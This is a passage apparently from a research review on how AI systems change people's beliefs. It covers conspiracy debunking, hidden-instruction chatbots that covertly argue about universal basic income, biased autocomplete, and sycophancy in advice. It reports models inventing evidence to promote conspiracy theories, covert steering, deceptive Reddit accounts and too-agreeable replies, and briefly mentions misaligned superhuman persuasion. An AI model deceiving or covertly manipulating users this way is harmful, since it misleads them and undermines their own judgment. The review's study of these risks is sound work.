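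Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as a demand effect, in which participants say what they think the researchers want to hear. That is a good reason to think the remaining 1.9 points are real, but it doesn't apply to the 11 that disappeared. Some of those could have been a demand effect, and others could have been real changes that faded as people forgot the arguments or heard the other side. A demand effect is less likely to explain the AI's lead over humans, because both argued for the same proposals and participants did not know which they were talking to.

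### Why information might change attitudes

If an AI changes people's attitudes by telling them relevant facts they didn't know, their new attitudes may better reflect what they want. That is less likely if the AI leaves out facts that support the other side or gives people more claims than they can evaluate.

Some results fit the idea that the AI corrects ignorance. Its lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). The AI was also less persuasive when Lin and colleagues barred it from using facts, although Chen and colleagues point out that this ban could make an AI generally worse at conversation.

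But correcting ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because in the 2026 experiments inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants said they had learned as much from them. People may have been weighing the evidence sensibly, but they could not tell which of it was false, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

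Part of the effect must come from the one-sided selection of facts. Chen and colleagues' AIs persuaded some opponents of a higher minimum wage to support it, and some supporters to oppose it. Both groups may have learned true facts, but each heard mainly those that favoured one conclusion. None of these experiments tested how much of the shift would remain if the same AI then presented the best facts for the other side. If people who heard both sides still changed their minds, that would be better evidence that they had been missing something important.

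The evidence on whether the AI overwhelms people's scrutiny is weaker. Psychologists have found that attitudes formed without careful thought tend to fade faster, so if the AI's long, rapid messages had prevented people from thinking, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans', but the estimate for the humans is too imprecise to show which faded faster. The AI had a smaller effect when the researchers slowed it down, but they also reduced its message length and number of claims at the same time. People may have had more time to think of objections, or they may just have heard fewer arguments.

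Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot explain why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim might persuade people a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. Researchers could test the effect of speed by presenting the same claims faster or slower, and the effect of the list's length by adding true but irrelevant claims.

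People's opinion of the source also affects how much it persuades them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics by arguing for the view most economists hold. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

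## Factual beliefs that stay changed after a dialogue

In the political experiments, most of the attitude change disappeared within weeks, but factual beliefs may stay changed for longer. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether an AI could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, which explain important events as secret plots by powerful people. Earlier attempts to correct such beliefs usually had modest effects, which often shrank or vanished among the most committed believers.

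### How the experiments worked

Participants first described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. An AI summarised the theory in a sentence, and they rated their confidence that it was true from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then randomly assigned participants to discuss the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, or to have an unrelated conversation. Over three rounds of messages, the model used evidence to try to rebut each person's reasons. Both groups then rated the theory again, and participants in the first of the two experiments also rated it ten days and two months later.

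Suppose someone believes NASA staged the moon landings, and their reason is that the flag seems to wave in the film. A general leaflet might not mention the flag, but the AI can explain that the astronauts set it moving when they twisted the pole, and that there was no air to slow it down.

The conversations lowered participants' belief in the conspiracy theories they discussed by about 20%, so someone who began at 80 would typically end at about 64. The effect was still there two months later. Participants also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories they had not discussed. The AI seems to have persuaded them with accurate information. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

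### The expression of concern and the correction

In 2026, *Science*, which had published the article, issued an expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to possible problems while a journal investigates. Phelan describes two errors in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The published analysis did not screen out participants the way the article described, and a mistake in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. These errors made it hard to reproduce some of the article's exact numbers. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes Costello as saying that none of the findings would change.

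The researchers posted corrected data in September 2026 under the title *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The 2024 article reported 2,190 conspiracy believers. The corrected samples contain 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and the main analyses use the 2,044 who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The second experiment took place in two waves, and the correction uses only the later one for the results on intentions to protest.

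The main findings did not change after the correction. The corrected abstract still reports a fall in belief of about 20% and an effect at two months, across a wide range of theories and even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. The correction uses the same method for the main calculations and the same rules about whose follow-up answers count. It therefore shows that the errors did not produce the findings, but it does not show that a different analysis would produce the same findings.

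Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results with new data in two independent experiments. The two-month result has less support than the immediate one, because only the first of the original experiments included follow-ups.

### Which parts of the dialogue matter

In *Just the Facts*, the same three researchers investigated why the dialogues work. They randomly assigned 1,290 people (1,297 in an earlier draft) to eight versions of the conversation. One version closely copied the original, and each of the others changed one feature. The table shows how far belief fell on the 0–100 scale.

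| Version | People | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 333 | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
| Participants rated their belief before giving their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
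| AI told not to use evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. An earlier version of *Just the Facts* reported no effect under this ban, but the current one finds a small effect that is unlikely to be due to chance. The other features may still matter a little, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more.

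When the researchers banned the AI from using evidence and reasoning, it used stories and appeals to empathy instead. The comparison therefore shows that factual argument works better than those methods, but it can't show whether the evidence or the reasoning mattered more, because the ban covered both.

Replies about half as long, with 18 factual claims per conversation instead of 26, worked about as well, if not better. In the political experiments, however, AIs that made more claims were generally more persuasive. This may be because conspiracy believers have told the AI what convinced them, so a few facts that answer those reasons may be enough. People discussing a policy have often not said why they hold their opinion, so the AI has to try many arguments.

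Another experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, GPT-5.2, tested whether the back-and-forth matters. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue, 11.8 after a single message written for that participant, and 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. The single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 100%. The researchers had selected people with high first ratings, but the small drop after an unrelated chat shows that regression to the mean explains little of the effect.

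Most participants became less sure of their theory without rejecting it. Of those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it after the full dialogue, compared with 1.5% after the unrelated chat. The average rating after the dialogue was 65.9, still closer to "probably true" than to "uncertain".

Deference to a machine does not seem to be why people change their minds. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment with 955 people in which the dialogues reduced belief whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a person. *Just the Facts* combined three experiments and found that the effect was about two points larger for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. But people with fairly low trust still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group. Similarly, in the experiments on moral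 advice, people followed advisers they said they distrusted.

### Other theories and breaking news

The method also works on beliefs tied to prejudice. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, 1,224 US adults who endorsed such a theory talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or took part in one of two control conditions. The dialogue substantially reduced their belief compared with the controls. Participants who started with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to see them more favourably. The ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism and supported the study, describes the reduction as durable.

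If evidence is what changes people's minds, an AI should change them less when little evidence exists. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All participants (472 in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment) held conspiratorial views of the event. Compared with an unrelated chat, a dialogue with an AI about their own theory lowered belief in it by 7.0 points after the Trump attack and 7.5 after Kirk's death (d of about 0.37 in both). These effects are smaller than those for older theories, as expected, but the experiments on older theories also used different models and participants.

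Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on evidence than in dialogues about older theories and more often urged caution while the facts were unclear. The dialogue did not increase trust in the official explanation of that attack, perhaps because officials had explained little yet.

The dialogues also worked better than a list of 15 checked facts about the event, by 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 in the Kirk experiment. A single personal message succeeded in *Just the Facts*, which suggests that the list was weaker mainly because it didn't address each reader's own reasons, not because readers couldn't reply to it. The comparison is not exact, though, because the list also didn't argue for a conclusion. But in the political experiments, personal information made little difference, perhaps because knowing someone's age and party helps an AI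 much less than knowing which evidence they find convincing.

Costello and colleagues later asked participants about new events instead of the theories they had discussed. About two months after the first attack on Trump, police charged another man with trying to assassinate him. Among the 270 believers who returned, those who had the debunking dialogue had roughly half the odds of thinking that the truth about this second incident would be hidden from most people. A month after the Kirk experiment, however, the dialogue had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church. The dialogue group's belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but this difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for who had returned. It is therefore uncertain whether debunking one theory makes people more sceptical of the next.

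### Models told to promote conspiracy theories

A model that can find convincing evidence against a theory may also be able to invent convincing evidence for it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either for or against it. The AI was free to lie in three of the experiments, but in the other its instructions required it to use only accurate claims. The table shows how many points belief moved on the 0–100 scale in the direction the AI argued for.

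| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When the AI was free to lie, belief in conspiracy theories rose about as readily as it fell. OpenAI's usual safeguards did not stop GPT-4o from promoting them. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote a theory and argued against it, so belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to persuade.

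In the first experiment, 16% of participants shifted by 40 points or more when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor, a difference the averages don't show. Promotion persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller group to give theirs up almost entirely. Participants still rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5). They had chosen theories they found partly credible, so they may have enjoyed hearing them supported.

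Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds without significantly weakening its debunking. The rise shrank partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations, often arguing against it instead as it listed accurate facts. Even when it argued for the theory, it was less persuasive than without the instruction.

But an AI can mislead people with true statements, for instance by leaving out context. In the first experiment, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which the AI promoted the belief. Checking each claim separately would therefore miss some of the deception.

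### Whether correction undoes the damage

After the final ratings, the researchers told participants if the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. One participant was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The participant's confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

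In the first experiment, average belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, it ended 3.2 points below. Costello and colleagues conclude that the corrections "more than undid" the effect of the false persuasion.

That is true compared with the participants' first ratings, but people whose AI had argued against the theory from the start ended 12.1 points lower in the first experiment and 12.9 points lower in the second. Some of the false persuasion may therefore have survived the correction. The comparison isn't exact, because the correction focused on the AI's false claims while the debunking dialogues addressed the participant's whole case. The correction also came at once and with an admission that the AI had misled people, and someone who meets a persuasive falsehood in ordinary life may never get either.

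Debunking changed what people would say in public more than promotion did, even though most of the models changed private beliefs about as much in either direction. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points, while promotion raised it by at most 9 points with any model. People may be more careful about what they post because spreading a falsehood could embarrass them.

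### How long different shifts last

The table shows how much of the immediate effect remained at follow-up in each study.

| Subject | Study | Follow-up | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Lyu and colleagues | 2 weeks | About 60% (deontological score), 75% (utilitarian score) |
| Everyday offences | Teng and colleagues | 2 weeks | No significant fading |
| Political opinions | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 1 month | 36–42% |
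| Election candidates | Lin and colleagues | Over 1 month | About a third |
| Policy proposals | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | About 10 months | 14% |
| Conspiracy theories | Costello and colleagues (2024) | 2 months | Effect still present |

The moral studies stopped after two weeks, and much of the fading in political shifts could have happened later, so these numbers don't show that moral shifts last longer than political ones. Regression to the mean may also explain much of what Teng's group found at two weeks. For conspiracy theories, the corrected abstract confirms an effect at two months but doesn't give its size, and "still present" could mean nearly all of the original effect or a small part of it.

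Changes to factual beliefs may last longer than changes to political views for two reasons. Voters keep hearing from the other side, while someone who has stopped believing the moon landing was faked may not hear a new argument for it in months. A fact that explains away a person's main evidence may also be easier to remember than a list of points about rail policy. To test these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people on factual and political questions for the same length of time.

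### Why a lasting change may be good or bad

A change in a factual belief is an improvement if the new belief is closer to the truth, however long the change lasts. A fact-check classed 91% of the theories in the promotion experiments as false and 2% as true. Weakening people's belief in a theory made them more accurate if the theory was false, even if the effect faded within a week, but less accurate if it was one of the few true ones. In that case, the harm would grow if the change lasted.

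In the experiment after Kirk's death, the AI wrongly claimed in 34 conversations that no one had murdered him. If the participants in those conversations had still believed this two months later, the result would have counted as a success on a measure of persistence. The promotion experiments don't show how long an AI's falsehoods would last, because the researchers corrected them immediately.

Moral and political shifts are harder to judge than factual ones, because no fact-checker can determine how wrong it is to hit a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. Someone may keep a new moral view because the argument for it was good, because they remember their last answer, or because they haven't heard the other side since. Likewise, a voter who returns to an old opinion may have forgotten a good argument or found the flaw in a bad one.

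## Influence the user did not ask for

An AI can influence people who knowingly discuss a conspiracy theory or a policy with it, but also people who only wanted help with a post or an answer about their budget. Researchers have tested the second case with writing assistants that suggest biased text and with a chatbot secretly instructed to bring up a policy.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

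*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of AI writing assistants. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some participants used an AI writing assistant configured to argue for one side. The assistant influenced both the opinions expressed in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

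In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues tested autocomplete, which suggests how to continue a text as someone types. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about societal issues with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The issues included standardised testing in schools, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A survey afterwards found that participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's side. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale.

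Most participants did not realise what had happened, as an earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, had already reported. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Warnings about sycophantic chatbots failed in much the same way.

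The suggestions also moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did. According to Digital Watch, the researchers think this is because users write the biased view themselves, and people tend to adopt views they have put into their own words. But Particle.news reports that attitudes shifted even among people who did not accept the suggested text. If so, writing the words can't be the whole explanation. Suggestions might also shift opinions by bringing a consideration to mind just as someone is deciding what to say. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a detailed account of how AI suggestions introduce new ideas into people's writing.

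In these experiments, the researchers planted the bias. *IssueBench* (2025) tests whether models show bias without such instructions. It combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates for writing requests to make about 2.5 million prompts. The issues and templates all come from real conversations with AI. The concern is that a popular model could push many readers and writers in the same direction, for example by tending to write negatively about AI regulation whenever people ask for an essay on it, even if its developer did not intend this.

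### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed quickly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a company could steer its users more discreetly.

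They built a chatbot service with web search, file uploads and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants who already used another AI could bring along a document describing their preferences, so that the new chatbot would suit them from the start. For four weeks everyone used it without any steering on the main topic, partly for paid tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks:

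- 1,422 people had a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone.
- 1,106 people had the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people had the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view of UBI.

The researchers gave the chatbot hidden instructions to mention universal basic income only when a conversation already touched on subjects like jobs, money or taxes, and to add one or two sentences of argument at most once per conversation. For people with no view either way, the researchers chose at random which side the chatbot would argue. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, but chose what to talk about.

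Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income (UBI) to give the chatbot a good chance of influencing people, since few Americans have firm opinions about it and it comes up naturally when people talk about work or money. Even so, the chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested economic topics to everyone's home screen. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen UBI mentioned at least once.

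Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes 0.034 SD towards the chatbot's side, while the single overt conversation moved them 0.36 SD. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shift would have been about 1 percentage point from the covert persuasion and 21 from the overt conversation. The covert effect on attitudes was barely statistically significant, and the 1-point shift was not significant. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect grew over time.

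### Exposure and acceptance

The covert persuasion could have failed because people rarely met the argument or because it did little to those who did. The figure of 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, counting those who never received it. It depends on both:

effect of assignment = rise in share exposed × effect per exposed person

Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who got at least one argument for the chatbot's side by 51 percentage points. (This is less than the 60% who saw UBI mentioned, because some mentions did not argue the assigned side.) The effect per exposed person is therefore:

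0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The calculation assumes that the hidden instructions did not affect people who never received the argument, which seems reasonable here. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.14 SD.

If incomplete exposure were the only reason the covert effect was smaller, exposed people would have moved by 0.36 SD, as they did after the overt conversation, and the effect of assignment would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. Incomplete exposure therefore explains a factor of two in the tenfold gap between the covert and overt effects. The remaining factor of five arises because the argument had less effect on the people who encountered it covertly.

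Part of that factor comes from the small dose. The median covert conversation had 54 words in sentences that named UBI, compared with 212 in the overt one. Exposed people averaged fewer than three covert conversations over eight weeks. Velez and colleagues also report that people whose earlier chats had offered more openings for UBI got more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded. This is weak evidence that extra doses don't work, because if every covert conversation had the same small effect, the groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, which the experiment could not reliably detect.

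Fading probably also explains part of the gap between the overt and covert effects. The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, while many people in the covert group had last read an argument about UBI days or weeks earlier. Among participants who had talked about a suitable subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect per exposed person was 0.14 SD. People chose when to have those conversations, so this comparison is less trustworthy than the main one. The overt effect would also have shrunk with time, to about 0.14 SD after a month if it had faded as fast as GPT-4o's effect in the large UK experiment. That would be roughly four times the covert effect instead of ten. The researchers had planned a survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

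A test on the same service in July 2026, before the UBI experiment, helps separate the effect of the hidden instructions from the effect of the topic's rarity. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to argue to some of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the others both sides. The table compares the result with those for UBI.

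| Treatment | Compared with | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Covert, UBI, everyone assigned | Ordinary chatbot | 0.03 |
| Covert, UBI, per exposed person | Ordinary chatbot | 0.07 |
| Covert, social media, people told to discuss it | Balanced chatbot | 0.17 |
| Overt, UBI, one conversation | Chat about autumn | 0.36 |

The social media effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and was no longer detectable about nine weeks after the instructions were removed. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would need overt persuasion to have a meaningful effect. But the chatbot's aim was also hidden in the social media test, and it moved people several times as much as the remarks about UBI did. Whether people discuss the subject seems to matter more than whether the persuasion is overt. A company could therefore have a larger covert effect on subjects that its users bring up themselves.

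People may also be less inclined to defend their opinions against an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said an AI was harder to persuade, often because they thought it had no real opinion or a fixed one, and they apparently saw little point in trying. These questions matter little to most people, who may argue harder about an issue like abortion, whether with a person or an AI.

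### What users noticed

People in the covert group gave slightly higher ratings than those with the ordinary chatbot when asked whether it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and whether it felt biased (0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or to keep using it (by 0.11 SD on each). These differences are between 0.12 and 0.14 points on the five-point scales. By comparison, people who had the overt conversation rated the AI as trying to persuade them 1.55 SD more than those who had chatted about autumn.

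Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion therefore has a commercial cost, since users who sense it may leave. The direction of the result supports them, but the experiment can't show whether people would have left, because participants were paid to have ten conversations a week. The covert group also sent about as many messages and trusted the chatbot about as much as the others did. A small drop in willingness to recommend the chatbot might matter to a company with many competitors, but a company that badly wanted a policy changed might accept it.

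Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. Few people have made up their minds about UBI, and the payments and added news stories gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade than ordinary use would. Other features made it harder. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to be more persuasive or have it rely on biased sources. Participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them wary. They had also used the chatbot for only a month beforehand. Because the experiment covered a single issue, it can't show what would happen if a chatbot leaned the same way on many issues for years, although that would also leave more evidence for outside auditors to find.

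### Does laboratory persuasion carry over?

The contrast between the two conversations in this experiment is part of a wider dispute about whether AI is as persuasive in ordinary life as it is in studies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AIs out-persuade champion debaters, but they tested people who had agreed to talk. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that this is persuasion in "easy mode", because participants volunteer their attention and may not hold their views strongly. On this view, if AI were as persuasive in ordinary life, campaigns and governments should by now be having visible success with it.

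Tadepalli finds little sign that AI-generated advertisements swayed voters in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on them. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending but lost badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. If the advertisements had caused a late swing, the polls should have underestimated the Republicans instead. Foreign influence operations have done no better. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT documented five, and none gained a real audience. Many had the chatbot write replies to their own posts.

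The election results are weak evidence about the effects of conversations with AI. Advertisements made with AI lack the strengths that the experiments found, such as answering a person's objections with many facts, because those strengths need a conversation. Many other things move an election by a few points, so an AI effect of one point in either direction would be undetectable in the vote totals.

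Tadepalli's figures on campaign chatbots are more to the point. One campaign that used AI to text voters reported that only 1.7% of them replied. If every one of those people had then moved as much as participants did in the overt UBI conversation, the effect across all the voters contacted would have been:

0.017 × 21 percentage points ≈ 0.36 percentage points

That could decide a very close race, but it is far below the 21 points an experiment would report. Simon likewise considers persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting attention the hard part. According to an estimate Simon cites, once campaigns have paid to reach people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is real but too small to transform campaigning.

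Others think the experiments could understate what AI can do. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, points to a covert test that Zurich researchers ran on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to challenge. Accounts run by GPT-4o ranked in the 98th percentile of users for how often they changed minds. When OpenAI had paid raters judge arguments the same model wrote for such posts, it reached only about the 78th percentile. The accounts also posed as, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, which no ethics board would normally allow. Linch argues that this makes the test more realistic, since people who misuse AI will also lie.

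Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects, and places today's AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader in persuasiveness. The Reddit result doesn't contradict Tadepalli and Simon either, because people who post on ChangeMyView are already attentive, while campaigns struggle to get people's attention.

A different reply is that future persuasion won't need a willing audience. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a scenario in which AIs influence a person's friends and social media as well as the person, until they shape nearly everything that person reads and become hard to ignore. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) adds that very persuasive AI could "entrench preferences" that people would not have reached by reflecting more carefully. Both arguments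 concern AIs that are more capable or more embedded in people's lives than today's, so neither conflicts with the evidence from 2026.

On present evidence, the sceptics are probably right about mass political persuasion by AI, though their argument depends on the audience being unwilling. Most people don't want to discuss policy with a machine, and pressing them to do so puts them off.

### Advice that people seek out

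Tadepalli says the argument covers only political persuasion and persuasion on social media. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive a sister has chosen the subject, is paying attention and wants an answer. The two obstacles in the UBI experiment do not apply in the same way, because the AI does not have to find an opening for its opinion, and that opinion fills the whole reply instead of a sentence or two.

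The table shows how often such requests occur in conversations with Claude. The political figures, which Velez and colleagues cite from Anthropic, cover US conversations in the last week of September 2026. The figures on personal guidance come from Anthropic's study of March and April.

| Subject | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Request for a voting recommendation | 0.01% |
| Elections or voting | 0.5% |
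| Politics, policy or social issues of any kind | 5.75% |
| What the user should do in their own life | 6% |

Conversations that touch on politics are about as common as requests for personal guidance, but users rarely ask Claude how to vote. They do so in about one conversation in 10,000, whereas they ask what to do in their own lives in about one in 17. The two samples differ in country and method, but not enough to explain a several-hundredfold gap.

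Most personal guidance is not about morals. Health makes up 27% of it, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?*. Requests about relationships are therefore about 0.7% of all conversations. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships. Multiplying the shares gives:

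0.06 × 0.12 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0018

That is roughly one conversation in 550. If a service with 100 million conversations a day had users and models similar to Claude's, about 180,000 times a day someone would ask about a relationship and get a reply that is too agreeable.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for conversations in which people hand their judgment over to an AI. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic or the University of Toronto, had Claude models rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for three risks: that the AI might give the user a false picture of reality, and that the user might leave moral judgments or important personal actions to the AI. For moral judgments, the rating was "moderate" if a user regularly treated the AI as the arbiter of right and wrong, and "severe" if the user did so systematically, for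 instance by trusting only the AI's ethical guidance.

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of Claude use, so the overall average understates the risk in conversations about these other topics.

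The 8% figure needs some caution. The researchers compared the ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level on a four-level scale. A rater who confused "mild" with "moderate" would still count as agreeing, but the 8% depends on the boundary between those two levels. The ratings also measure only the potential for harm, and a person who asks an AI whether they behaved badly and gets a sensible answer may judge better as a result.

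In the conversations rated moderate or severe for moral judgments, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions like "am I wrong" or "what should I do". The AI most often judged someone's character, such as by calling a partner toxic or manipulative, and users rarely pushed back. The UBI experiment was nearly the reverse, since the chatbot had to wait for an opening and people took little notice of what it said.

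In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say what caused the increase, since different people may have been giving feedback or users may have grown more trusting.

The data don't show how much AI advice changes people's moral views, if at all. No one has run a version of the eight-week experiment for personal advice, in which some people are randomly assigned an AI that leans towards, say, ending difficult relationships. The closest evidence is the British trial in which about three-quarters of people said they had followed GPT-4o's advice on a personal problem, but the trial did not measure their values.

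Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had drafted and immediately regretting it ("it wasn't me"). The researchers found no cases of harm involving moral judgments, but they could detect one only if the user came to see the judgment as mistaken and said so in the same conversation. They would have missed someone who adopted the AI's view of a partner and believed it was their own.

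## Whether a changed answer is a changed preference

Someone who has adopted an AI's view as their own may give the same answer in a survey as someone who is only being polite. In the invented experiment on a charge for driving into a city centre, suppose that one participant, Maria, rates her support at 40 out of 100 before talking with the AI and at 60 afterwards. At least four explanations are possible:

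- Maria only reports differently. She dislikes the charge as much as ever but guesses that the researchers hope for a higher number.
- Maria has new information. She always wanted a faster bus to work, and the AI told her that the charge would clear the road for buses.
- Maria values something different. She used to care most about cheap driving, and now she cares more about the air that children breathe near the main road.
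- Maria had no settled preference. She had never thought about the charge, so she came up with 40 when the survey asked and with 60 after hearing some arguments.

The difference matters to an AI that tries to serve Maria. If she was being polite, an AI that campaigned for the charge on her behalf would be acting on a wish she doesn't have. If she learned about the buses, and the claim was true, she has found a better way to get what she already wanted. If she now puts clean air before cheap driving, the conversation has changed what she cares about. If she had no settled preference, it is unclear what the AI should have been serving.

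### Answers meant to please

If Maria raised her rating to please the researchers, the change is a demand effect. Researchers can test how easily this happens by telling some participants what result the study expects. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) did this with 11 standard tasks and estimated upper limits on demand effects. These limits averaged 0.13 standard deviations. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* describes similar tests with 2,254 people, including one on a moral dilemma and one on attitudes to groups. Participants understood what the researchers expected but did not change their answers. In a recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that demand effects are likely to have a limited impact.

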